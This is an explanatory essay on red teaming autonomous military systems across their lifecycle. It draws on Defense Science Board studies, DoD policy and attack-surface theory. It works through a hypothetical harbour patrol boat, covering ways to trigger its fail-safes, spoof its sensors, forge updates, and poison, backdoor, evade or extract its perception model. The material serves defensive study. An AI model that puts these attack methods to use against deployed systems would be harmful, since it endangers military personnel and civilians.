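# Red teaming autonomous military systems from concept to fielding, and the attack surfaces that appear after deployment

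## Background: autonomous military systems, their lifecycle and what a red team does

An autonomous military system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without continuous human control, such as a boat that searches for sea mines by itself. A red team is an independent group that attacks or challenges a system as an enemy would, to improve it. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) argued that red teams should work on autonomous systems at every stage, from the first concept to use by troops, because nobody will find all the ways of attacking such a system before it enters service.

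The board is a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, and its conclusions do not bind the Department of Defense. In November 2014 the under secretary in charge of buying weapons asked it which scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered wider use of autonomy. Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general at the Software Engineering Institute, led the study. The other members included retired generals and admirals, people from weapons laboratories, and employees of Boeing, Lockheed, IBM, Google and Amazon. The group concluded that the department should adopt autonomy faster, and it wanted red teams partly because commanders will not use machines they do not trust. On the day the study was released, Zenko noted in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the board made no specific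 recommendations about fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use.

The board explained its reasoning in a chapter on trust, alongside a drawing of a system's life as three rings. The innermost ring runs from experiments and doctrine through requirements, design, development, testing, training, operations and maintenance, then back to the start. The middle ring is modelling and simulation. The outermost is red teaming, which spans the whole cycle. The board put it there because autonomy technology is advancing fast, the systems' functions may evolve over time, and the systems are software-intensive, meaning that software mostly determines what they do and changing it changes their behaviour. The board wrote that together these factors bring "many more attack surfaces that will not all be discovered prior to deployment".

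An attack surface is all the points and channels through which an adversary can influence a system or extract information from it. A vulnerability is a weakness on that surface that an adversary can use to cause harm. The board used these terms loosely, and its "attack surfaces" seem to cover both. It also did not distinguish latent weaknesses, which are present when the system ships but missed by testers, from introduced weaknesses, which are created later by an update, a new use or a change in the surroundings. Better testing before deployment helps with latent weaknesses but can do little about introduced ones, because they do not exist yet.

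The board offered no count, incident or experiment to support its sentence. It relied on the judgement of experienced people, and the closest it came to an argument was a remark in the next chapter that every new capability brings a new vulnerability. The formal recommendation is also narrower than the drawing. The board asked the under secretary to require "Red teaming at all stages of autonomous system development", which leaves out fielding, training and operation, although the text elsewhere includes them.

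*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a Defense Science Board task force, reported that troops in combat often used unmanned systems in ways that neither the requirements nor the engineers had anticipated. It also noted that most experience until then came from places where the enemy posed little threat to the machines, and it warned programme managers about jamming and cyber-attack. The unanticipated uses are modest evidence for introduced weaknesses, because a machine in a new role meets conditions that its testers never set up.

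In 2016, the vast majority of the US military's unmanned vehicles were still remotely controlled. The Pentagon is now reorganising around autonomy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want a new four-star headquarters for the services' scattered drone efforts to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

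### Autonomy, AI and the three classes of weapon

The board defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity authorised to act within set boundaries. It distinguished this from automation, in which a system follows rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system develops and selects courses of action based on what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. For example, a drone that flies a fixed list of waypoints is automated, while one ordered to search a valley is autonomous if it works out its own route and changes it when the weather turns. The board conceded that no machine or person is strictly autonomous.

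The division of work between human and machine shifts from one phase of a mission to the next. Engineers have often tried to grade machines by "levels of autonomy", but the 2012 task force reviewed many such schemes and found them unhelpful because they imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. These shifts also matter for red teaming, since an enemy might try to provoke a handover from machine to human.

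The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, which means delegating a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence (AI), which is a means of getting the task done. The AI may learn from data or consist of complex hand-written rules. The distinction changes what testers measure. They judge an AI component mainly by its performance, such as the share of images in which it recognises a mine. They judge the autonomous system by its effectiveness, such as whether a ship can pass safely through the channel that the boat has searched. Good performance by the component does not guarantee that the system is effective. An attacker can also target the system without touching the AI. The board pointed out that an adversary could exploit a rule that sends a vehicle home when something goes wrong, and such a rule may be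 a few lines of ordinary code.

For weapons, US policy sorts systems by the human's part in choosing the target. The governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known by its number as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version of 2012. It has three classes:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
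- A human-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator watches and can step in to stop an engagement. The 2023 text calls it "operator-supervised".
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Strictly, this class contains the supervised one.

These classes determine how much scrutiny a weapon needs from senior officials, but they are a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to attack. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by a pilot is semi-autonomous, yet it depends on a seeker that an enemy may be able to deceive, just as a fully autonomous weapon does. Most military uses of autonomy are not weapons, and the board's case for red teaming covers those too.

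People outside the department do not share its vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that no international forum has an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, says that people routinely confuse the narrower classes with one another. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

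There is also disagreement about which parts of a system count as the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still read the directive as being about the drone or the missile. They write that the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, and that the definition should include that software. How this is settled will partly determine what a red team may test, because a team permitted to attack only the drone won't try feeding false reports to the network that commands it.

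### From concept to retirement

The lifecycle of a military system runs from concept through design, development, testing, fielding (delivery to military units), training, operation and upgrade to retirement. A conventional vehicle goes through these stages roughly in order. The board expected autonomous systems to return to earlier stages repeatedly, because new software keeps arriving and what the machine and its crew learn in use feeds back into the design.

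The two kinds of testing that matter most here are developmental and operational. Developmental testing looks for faults and checks the system against its specification while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission when typical users run it in realistic conditions. In a developmental test of the mine-hunting boat, testers might place dummy mines at known positions and count how many the sonar finds. In an operational test, an ordinary crew might run the boat for a week in a busy channel with fishing nets, bad weather and a tired operator.

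The department has traditionally kept the two apart, with different organisations in charge and one phase ending before the next begins. The board objected that this separation conflicts with the best known methods for managing software that learns, which alternate small releases with small tests throughout the software's life. By 2025 the department's own guidebook had adopted much of this criticism. It describes contractor, developmental, operational and post-acceptance testing as one overlapping continuum. It also lists the move to that continuum among the main challenges, so the old sequence was evidently still in use. The 2023 directive calls for further testing when an autonomous weapon is later changed.

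Red teaming differs from both kinds of testing, even when they include enemy action. The board wanted tests to include "expected adversary-induced environments", such as electronic warfare, but testers can reproduce only the enemy behaviour written into their plan. Finding the rest requires a red team, whose job is to depart from that plan.

### What makes a group a red team

The board described a red team as an independent group that challenges an organisation "with the mindset of an adversary to improve the process or the product". The team's targets include doctrine and the plans for using a system as well as the system itself. Elsewhere the board added that a red team has to understand the mission.

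A red team that adopts an adversary's mindset starts with what the enemy wants, which is not always obvious, and then considers how the enemy could act against the machine to achieve it. The board observed that an adversary might neutralise an autonomous weapon by making it more likely to kill civilians or friendly troops, since its owners would then stop using it. A tester who checks only whether the weapon can hit its target would not look for this kind of attack.

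A red team differs from a real attacker or a stunt because it aims to improve the system. Someone has to receive the findings, rank them, fix what is worth fixing and check that the fixes hold. Without these steps, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise", according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025).

It is hard for a red team to be both independent and knowledgeable about the mission. The people who built an autonomous boat know it best, but they share the assumptions that a red team exists to question, and their careers may depend on the boat passing. Complete outsiders have neither problem, but they can spend their whole budget learning how the boat works and then attack parts that do not matter. Secrecy makes this worse. The board noted that the necessary expertise is scattered, often in compartments whose members may not talk to one another.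 It proposed a community in which red teams could share methods without sharing every secret.

The board's answer to the tension was that a red team should be "intimately related, though still independent in thought" to the programme. This standard is weak because nobody can inspect independence of thought. The board itself neglected it later in the same chapter, when it suggested that military laboratories and federally funded research centres take part in both prototype development and red teaming, but did not warn against one laboratory doing both for the same machine. A firmer arrangement would separate access from authority. The team could have the design documents, the source code and time with the operators, but report to someone who is not responsible for the programme's schedule. Generous access need not make the exercise unrealistic, because a serious enemy may steal the documents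 or capture a vehicle and then study it for years. A red team with a few weeks needs some help to stand in for that enemy.

### Where the practice came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. Modern red teaming took shape in the United States during the Cold War. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. These teams attacked plans and assumptions, and red teams began attacking computers later.

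The best-known red-team demonstration against computers was Eligible Receiver 97. For five days in June 1997, a team from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, played the part of North Korea, Iran and Cuba and attacked government networks without warning the defenders. The team had no inside information and used hacking software available to anyone on the internet. It gained full administrative control on more than 36 government networks and got into the computers of US Pacific Command. This result is weaker evidence for putting independence before inside knowledge than it first appears, because the team did long reconnaissance beforehand and exploited common flaws in ordinary office computers, where an expert's skill carries over from one target to the next. An autonomous vehicle with purpose-built software and secret tactics gives outsiders much less information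 to use.

### Neighbouring activities and hard cases

Four other activities resemble red teaming, and organisations sometimes report them under its name.

In acceptance testing, a buyer checks a delivered product against agreed requirements. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming similar to it "in many ways", and both check before release whether a product will serve its users. The main difference is that a red team's most valuable finding is a harm the requirements don't cover, so there is no right answer written in advance to test against.

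Penetration testing is closer to red teaming. Specialists try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission and within an agreed scope, and the defenders usually know they are coming. A red team might use the same techniques, but it works towards an enemy's goal and chooses its methods to suit that goal. If the goal is for a ship to hit a mine in an area declared clear, the team may break into the minehunting boat's software, deceive its sonar, or work out that the crew ignores the boat's warnings after the third false alarm. A penetration tester would normally report only the first of these.

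Opposing forces are troops who play the enemy in military exercises. They think like an adversary, but their purpose is to train the unit facing them, and the equipment is usually taken as given. An exercise can double as red teaming if the opposing force may attack the machine however it chooses and someone passes the results to the engineers. That is presumably why the board's outer ring also includes training.

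Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm through failures, mistakes or bad interactions between its parts. It does not assume an enemy. An analyst can often set aside two unlikely faults because they will hardly ever coincide, but an attacker may deliberately cause both at once. Hazard analysis and red teaming still inform each other, since a list of dangerous states is also a list of things an enemy might want to cause.

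The four conditions also help with less clear cases, such as a company attacking its own drone before delivery. The company knows the drone better than anyone else, and its engineers may be ingenious attackers, but they usually lack independence. They share the designers' assumptions about how the drone will be used, and a serious finding delays payment. Their work is security testing, which any buyer should want. It becomes red teaming when the company has a separate group that did not build the drone and can send its findings to the buyer unedited. An in-house team can therefore qualify, because its reporting line matters more than its employer.

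A second case is a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out radio signals, which a test range switches on during a drone's flight at a planned time and strength. The drone faces a hostile condition but no adversary, because nobody times the jamming to do the most harm or changes the approach when the drone copes. Engineers learn how the drone handles that amount of jamming. The flight would become a red-team exercise if a team used the same jammer with orders to make the mission fail by any means the range allows.

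A program that generates attacks automatically is the hardest of the three to classify. Current usage leans towards counting it as red teaming, and Majumdar and colleagues list "Continuous Automated Red Teaming" among current methods in cybersecurity. But when a program tries thousands of distorted images on a target recogniser, people have chosen the goal, decided which results count as harm and set the limits of the search. On the definition used here, those people are the red team and the program is their tool. The distinction is less clear if a program can choose its own goals and routes. Even then, it may not be independent of the developer. If it searches inside the developer's own simulator, it inherits every assumption in that simulator and cannot find weaknesses the simulator leaves out, however much computing it uses.

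### Red teaming the model and red teaming the system

Many people now use "red teaming" to mean automatic attacks on image recognisers and chatbots, which Majumdar and colleagues regard as a loss. In their account, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues argue that as red teaming spread rapidly, it narrowed from questioning a whole undertaking to looking for flaws in generative models that companies had already built.

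They propose separating red teaming into two levels. Model-level red teaming, which they call "micro-level", tests where the model's abilities end, which unusual inputs expose unexpected behaviour, and what risks the model carries before deployment. System-level or "macro-level" red teaming covers everything around the model, including data, software, people and procedures, across seven stages that correspond roughly to those of a military system's lifecycle.

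| Stage in Majumdar and colleagues | What the red team examines | Nearest military stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether AI suits the problem at all; how adversaries might exploit the finished system | Concept |
| Design | Architecture, links to other systems, behaviour outside the intended conditions | Design |
| Data | Where the data came from, who could corrupt it, what it leaves out | Design and development |
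| Development | Outside code, development tools, the process of training the model | Development |
| Deployment | Delivery of updates, recovery from failed updates, behaviour of real users | Fielding and operation |
| Maintenance | Monitoring, gradual loss of performance, side effects of changes | Operation and upgrade |
| Retirement | Leftover data, other systems that still depend on the old one | Retirement |

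Majumdar and colleagues make data one of their seven stages. The board's rings have no separate place for data, although the board did worry that an enemy could "mis-train" a machine that learns in the field. The board also included troop training, which is not a separate stage for Majumdar and colleagues.

A model-level red team looks for images that a drone's target recogniser misclassifies. A system-level team also examines who supplied the training images, how new versions of the recogniser reach the drone, what the drone does when the recogniser's confidence is low, and whether the operator can tell that something is wrong. It could find, for example, that the drone accepts a forged update, which model-level tests would miss.

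It is harder to judge how far practice has narrowed. Majumdar and colleagues base their argument on the literature and companies' published methods, not on a count or sample of red-team exercises. They write about commercial generative AI, so their argument is not evidence that military red teams have made the same mistake. They also grant that cybersecurity methods may not carry over fully to AI, which behaves probabilistically.

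They object to treating red teaming as a strictly adversarial exercise and would bring in managers, lawyers and ethicists to ask whether a project should exist at all. Someone should ask that, but if every critical question counts as red teaming, the term no longer distinguishes the work that people do only when they imagine an enemy. For a system that will face a real enemy, the board's narrower condition is worth keeping, along with the wide view of the system that Majumdar and colleagues recommend.

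## What the attack surface of an autonomous system consists of

To attack a whole system, a red team first needs a list of the places where an enemy could get at it. Software engineers already had a way to make such a list for programs. Michael Howard of Microsoft informally introduced the idea of an attack surface. He listed the Windows features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and gave more weight to the riskier ones. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the expert's list with a formal definition.

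They describe a program together with its environment, which consists of an adversary, a store of shared data and whatever other systems the program deals with. The program's attack surface is then a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the routines that receive data from the environment or send data to it.
- C is the set of channels, the connections through which outsiders reach those routines, such as a network socket.
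- I is the set of untrusted data items, meaning files and other lasting data that both the program and the adversary can reach. An adversary might write to a file today that the program reads tomorrow.

An entry point can be indirect. If one routine receives a password and passes it to a second routine for checking, the second is also an entry point because data from outside the system reaches it.

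The model can also be used to compare programs. Program A has a larger attack surface than program B if, in the same environment, A's three sets contain everything in B's and at least one of them contains something more. Manadhata and Wing proved that, other things being equal, every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, and A has additional ones. But they count any run of events in which data crosses the boundary as a potential attack, including harmless uses, so a larger surface does not necessarily give an enemy more attacks that work. To judge which openings matter, they weigh the damage an attacker could do through each one against the effort of gaining access to it.

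The attack surface is distinct from faults, vulnerabilities and exploits. Suppose a boat's software crashes whenever a radio message exceeds a certain length. The radio and the routine that reads its messages are part of the attack surface. The crash is a fault, a departure from what the designers intended. It is also a vulnerability if an enemy can cause harm by sending such a message. An exploit is the message that causes the crash, or the tool that produces the message. Fixing the routine removes the vulnerability but leaves the surface unchanged, whereas removing the radio shrinks the surface.

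A large surface can therefore have few vulnerabilities, though in practice larger surfaces tend to have more. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) estimated the surface of Windows 8 from records of which routines were active. The estimated surface contained 48.4% of the compiled program files and 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, so known vulnerabilities were almost nineteen times as common per file inside it as outside. Some of that gap may exist only because attackers and researchers both look for flaws in code that outsiders can reach.

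Other definitions are looser. *Attack Surface Definitions* quotes some that range from a list of open connections and services to all the code, protocols and practices available to users. The official American definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *attack surface*, covers the points on a boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. "Cause an effect" is the useful part for a machine out in the open, because an enemy can dazzle a camera without entering anything. The narrower software definition still has one feature worth keeping, which is that a surface exists only relative to an environment, so a boat's surface changes when it leaves a guarded home port for a hostile coast.

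### A patrol boat, layer by layer

A hypothetical unarmed, uncrewed boat patrols the approaches to a naval harbour. It looks for craft that should not be there, follows them and alerts a supervisor ashore, who oversees several such boats. Cameras, a radar and a thermal imager feed a perception model, a program trained on labelled pictures to tell a fishing boat from a raiding craft. A software planner chooses where the boat goes next. The boat finds its position by satellite, reports by radio and receives new software over the air.

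As security specialists usually do, the Defense Science Board sorted an attacker's aims into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the boat, these mean lost secrecy, corrupted behaviour and loss of use.

| Layer | What an adversary could influence | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | What the cameras, radar and thermal imager pick up | Corrupted behaviour; loss of use if they go blind |
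| Perception model | How the model labels what the sensors pick up, or what it learns in training | Corrupted behaviour; lost secrecy if an enemy copies the model |
| Planner | The boat's choices, by staging situations to which its rules respond predictably | Corrupted behaviour |
| Satellite positioning | The boat's estimate of where it is and what time it is | Corrupted behaviour from false signals; loss of use from jamming |
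| Data link | Orders to the boat and reports from it | Lost secrecy from eavesdropping, corrupted behaviour from forgery, loss of use from jamming |
| Update channel | The software, and through it everything the software controls | Chiefly corrupted behaviour, but any of the three |
| Control station | The supervisor's picture and the commands to every boat | Any of the three, across the fleet |
| Suppliers | Components, code, training data and models before delivery | Corrupted behaviour that may stay hidden; lost secrecy if designs leak |
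| Maintainers | Settings, sensors and storage, through physical access | Any of the three |
| Operators | What people believe about the boat, and so when they step in | Corrupted behaviour; loss of use if they stop trusting it |

Some layers expose far more of the fleet than others. A decoy usually misleads one boat for a while, but a forged update could alter every boat. Forging an update is harder if each boat refuses software without the maker's cryptographic signature. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) recommends checking whether model files are protected this way too, because a swapped perception model can do as much damage as swapped code. The board advised prioritizing the link channels that carry commands and updates, and planning for changes in which positioning sources are reliable. It named most of these openings without citing a case, so the map shows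 where to look but not how often enemies succeed.

The attack surface includes suppliers and maintainers because an attack can start long before a patrol. The board warned of "one touch" access, a single moment of physical or remote contact at any stage from design to the battlefield. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of research workshops, observed that developers of autonomous systems depend on open-source software and on a deep supply chain that they cannot control. The finished system inherits the weaknesses of its parts, and joining different parts can create new ones. For example, the makers of the boat's radar and its planner may each have worked carefully but made different assumptions about what a missing radar reading means.

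How much lost secrecy matters is open to dispute. The board called it a lesser concern than the other two harms, even though an autonomous system carries mission orders, target parameters and rules of engagement. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at the Software Engineering Institute about a drone swarm that guards a base under one operator. The defenders and the red team listed the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team put information first. One wargame cannot settle the order, but the red team had reason to rank information so high. An attacker who has read the boat's patrol plan knows when the harbour approach will be empty and may not need to deceive the boat.

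### What autonomy changes

Nearly every layer in the table also exists on a boat that somebody steers from the shore, but false data takes a different route on an autonomous boat. On the remotely steered boat, a false camera picture has to fool the person steering, whereas on the autonomous boat it goes to the perception model, then to the planner, then to the rudder. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the planner and the rudder control become indirect entry points for whatever light falls on the camera. Anyone within sight of the boat can supply that light without a password or network connection.

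A human operator also used to notice implausible information, and the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that this traditional "sanity check" may be missing from autonomous systems. A helmsman whose chart display suddenly put the boat two miles inland would look at the radar and distrust the chart. An autonomous boat will do so only if an engineer has programmed the comparison. The board recommended such reality checks on sensor inputs, and they are worth having, but they catch only the kinds of errors that somebody anticipated. A false position that drifts slowly might pass a check designed to catch jumps. The checks are also hard to test, and the guidebook reports few proven techniques for testing how a system diagnoses and counters these weaknesses by itself.

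Autonomy can also remove openings for attack. Jamming a piloted boat's radio link makes the boat useless, whereas an autonomous boat can keep radio silence for hours, giving an enemy less traffic to jam, overhear or forge. This complicates the board's claim that autonomy brings many more attack surfaces. If engineers remove remote steering, each boat has openings that the other lacks, and the formal comparison cannot rank them. If the navy keeps remote steering as a backup, as it probably would, the autonomous boat has all the piloted boat's openings plus its own, and the claim holds.

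### Protective functions as targets

A protective function, or fail-safe, has a trigger and a response. For a boat that loses its radio link, the trigger might be ten minutes of silence and the response a return to base. Engineers ordinarily check that the response is safe when the trigger is genuine. A red team also asks who else could cause the trigger condition and what they would gain. Even when the software works exactly as written, an enemy who jams the link for ten minutes sends the boat home, opens a gap in the patrol and perhaps learns where the base is.

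The board traced this kind of weakness to the design requirements, and the first protective step it listed was to examine them for unnecessary vulnerabilities. Return to base is the plainest example. Another is a boat that always gives way to avoid a collision, which may let a few small craft herd it off its route. The board also described an onboard simulator that tests each incoming command before the machine executes it, which can expose malicious orders. The same simulator could trigger the erasure of key data and programs if it predicted that the machine was about to be captured. An enemy able to stage a convincing capture might then get the boat to erase its own software.

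In the wargame that Walsh and colleagues described, the red team proposed 21 attacks, one of which was to trigger the drones' fail-safes by making sensors fail. The defenders had used a systematic method that works backwards from losses to the unsafe actions that could cause them, but they had not anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks, and 10 succeeded at least in part. A wargame cannot establish how such attacks would fare against real drones, so these figures are better evidence of gaps in the defenders' foresight than of success rates in combat.

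Removing a fail-safe is seldom the right fix, because nobody can recall a boat that ignores a lost link. Engineers can make the trigger harder to fake by requiring two independent signs of trouble. They can also make the response less useful to an enemy, for example by having the boat continue its patrol for an hour before it turns back. With either change, the boat will react later or stay out of contact longer in a real emergency.

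### Attacks on learned models

The perception model needs separate treatment because it learned its rules from examples. An adversary can therefore tamper with those examples, tamper with the model's inputs after training, or steal what it has learned. NIST (2025) defines and classifies these attacks and reviews the defences against them.

Evasion means altering an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. A smuggler might paint a pattern on his hull that makes an autonomous boat's model label the vessel a buoy, though a human lookout would still recognize it as a boat. In one experiment that NIST recounts, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. Physical patches like these are harder to produce than altered image files because they have to keep working as distance, angle and light change. The attacker doesn't need the boat's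 own model, because a pattern developed on a similar model often works on the original.

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on deceptive examples with the correct labels. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Other defences have a poor record, and one team that NIST cites defeated 13 published ones by tailoring its attacks to each. Comparing several sensors also helps, since paint that fools a camera may not affect a radar. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that its planned AI red team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors. Attackers can adapt to this too, and NIST notes that models which combine several kinds of data may be vulnerable to attacks on all of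 them at once.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. If a contractor retrains the boat's model every month on pictures from recent patrols, an adversary with access to the labelling could mark one type of raiding craft as a fishing boat. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, so routine measurements tend to reveal it. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases barely changes the overall score, and NIST calls it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The usual precautions are to restrict access to the data, record where each item came from and screen out items that look unlike the rest. The documented real cases involved systems that kept learning from data supplied by outsiders. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, for example, to try to corrupt its spam filter. A boat that learns from whatever it meets at sea would be similarly exposed.

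A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The boat's model might recognise every craft in testing but overlook any that flies a certain chequered pennant. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning needs influence over the training and, later, a way to show the model the trigger, so the attack involves both the supplier layer and the sensor layer. Defenders can search a model for patterns that reliably flip its answers and then retrain it. Most such methods assume that the trigger looks the same each time, and NIST cites a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

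Model extraction means learning enough about a model to copy it, typically by giving it many inputs and recording the outputs. An enemy who captured a patrol boat could build a rough copy of its model and test hull patterns on the copy in private. For models that users reach over a network, Harguess and Ward list access controls, query rate limits and logs that reveal unusual probing. These do little for a captured boat, because the enemy controls access and nobody friendly reads the logs. The defence there is encrypted storage or erasure, which brings back the problem of false triggers. Because extraction is often a step towards evasion, the board's view that secrecy is a lesser concern fits learned models badly.

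It is uncertain how much these attacks threaten real military systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* describes poisoning, physical patches and model stealing as confirmed mostly under controlled conditions and not yet demonstrated in operational settings. That could mean the attacks are fragile, or that few people have tried them there. Attackers may also not need them. When researchers examined 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial detector of fraudulent sites unsure, they found 100 deliberate evasions, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring images rather than mathematical optimisation. DARPA's programme manager is more concerned about combinations of attacks on the AI and the system around it, which nobody has fully explored. The agency has since given BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop tools for assessing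 military AI systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

### Decoys, misplaced trust and unused faults

Suppose an enemy sets a raft adrift with a heater on it, so that an autonomous boat will take it for a raiding craft. The boat's attack surface includes the thermal imager that registers the heat and the rule that sends the boat to investigate. The raft is not part of that surface but something the enemy sends through it, like a forged message.

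It is harder to say whether the boat has a vulnerability. The red team in the drone wargame tried three ways of getting an intruder past the swarm without triggering an alert. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed, because the defenders had given their own side printed tags that the drones could read. Walsh and colleagues left open whether wearing adversarial patches would work, pending a practical test. Creating ambiguous signatures elsewhere succeeded, because the drones automatically left their route to investigate and the defenders had no countermeasure. Manadhata and Wing define a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, and an error as a departure from the specification. The drones did what their designers wanted, so by this definition the attack exploited no vulnerability. The definition is too narrow for autonomous systems, because a red team that looked only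 for departures from the specification would have missed the attack that worked. A broader definition would count any weakness that an adversary can use to cause harm, including a badly chosen rule that the code implements correctly.

How an operator's misplaced trust relates to the attack surface depends on where the system ends. If the system is the boat alone, the operator is part of its environment. But an enemy has to beat the boat and its crew together, and in that larger system the operator's screen is an entry point and the operator's decisions lie on the path from false data to harm. Misplaced trust is a weakness at that entry point, not an entry point or channel itself, and it becomes a vulnerability if an enemy can use it, perhaps by making the screen show no threat during a raid. An enemy can also exploit too little trust. One attack in the wargame was to overwhelm the operator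 with alerts from many drones, after which the operator may not attend to a genuine alert. Better training or a better display may help more than any change to the boat's code.

The last case is a software fault that no enemy has ever used. It is already a vulnerability if an adversary could reach it and use it to do harm, even if nobody has written an exploit. A fault that no outside data can reach is not a vulnerability, but reachability is easy to misjudge. In the Windows 8 trial, 5.4% of the known vulnerabilities lay outside the estimated attack surface. Reachability can also change without anyone touching the faulty code. For example, a flaw in a diagnostic routine that runs only on an isolated workbench is harmless to the patrol boat until a maintainer connects the bench to a laptop that an enemy has infected.

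## Why testing before deployment cannot find every attack surface

A flaw that becomes reachable only when someone plugs in a laptop is easy for testers to miss, and there are several other ways to miss one. The Defense Science Board relied on them when it claimed that nobody will discover every attack surface before deployment, but it never set them out as an argument. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

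1. The space of situations is too large to test. An autonomous system can meet more combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action than anyone can try.
2. The system changes after testing. Engineers send it new software, and some machines go on learning in service.
3. Its connections and uses change. Units link it to other systems and give it new jobs.
4. The adversary observes and adapts. An enemy studies the fielded system and looks for whatever the testers left out.
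5. Knowledge of attacks advances. Researchers keep discovering kinds of attack that earlier testers did not know to try.

Therefore, some weaknesses will still be undiscovered when the system enters service. Each of the five premises independently gives a reason a weakness could remain, so a critic has to answer all five.

Some weaknesses found after deployment are latent, meaning that an enemy could already have used them on the day the system entered service. Testing misses them because there are too many possible situations to test and because some attack methods are discovered only later. Other weaknesses are introduced by changes to the system, its connections or its uses. An adversary can find a latent weakness or introduce a new one. For example, a smuggler who watches an autonomous patrol boat for a month may learn that it always turns the same way, a habit the boat had from the start.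 An enemy who feeds misleading experiences to a boat that learns at sea creates a weakness that was not there before.

Better testing can find a latent weakness only if testers know what to look for. Backdoors in learned models, for example, were first demonstrated a year after the board's report. A perception model delivered in 2016 might have contained one, but probably no test plan of the time would have included a search for it.

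The argument proves less than the board's wording suggests if "attack surface" is used in its strict sense. Engineers who know their boat can list most of its sensors, links and update channels before delivery. New connections add to that list later, but the other premises mainly concern undiscovered weaknesses in channels the engineers may already have listed.

### What a clean test record establishes

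The Department of Defense's guidebook puts the number of conditions and scenarios that an autonomous system may meet in the billions to trillions. It lists ten weather factors, such as temperature and visibility, eight terrain factors, and seven factors for background clutter, such as wildlife and radio traffic. If each of these 25 factors has only three settings, there are 3²⁵ combinations, or about 847 billion, without counting anything an enemy might do. A simulator running a thousand combinations per second would need about 27 years to test them all.

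Testers do not need to try every combination, because many of them do not affect how the machine behaves. The Defense Science Board recommended simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically, and then running live tests at the extremes to check that the simulation matches reality. This is sensible, and testers can use statistics to estimate how much confidence a test record without failures justifies.

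Suppose that a boat has an unknown probability p of failing on any one sortie, and that it completes n sorties without a failure. If the sorties are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 300 clean sorties, the bound is about 1%. The boat's true failure rate may be much lower, but 300 clean sorties are too few to rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about ten failures in the next thousand sorties. The navy would need about 300,000 clean sorties to lower the bound to one failure in 100,000.

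Even this modest result holds only if the test sorties are a random sample of the sorties the boat will later make, someone notices every failure, and the boat stays the same. Strictly, a software update resets n to zero, though engineers may have good reasons to think that most of the old evidence still applies.

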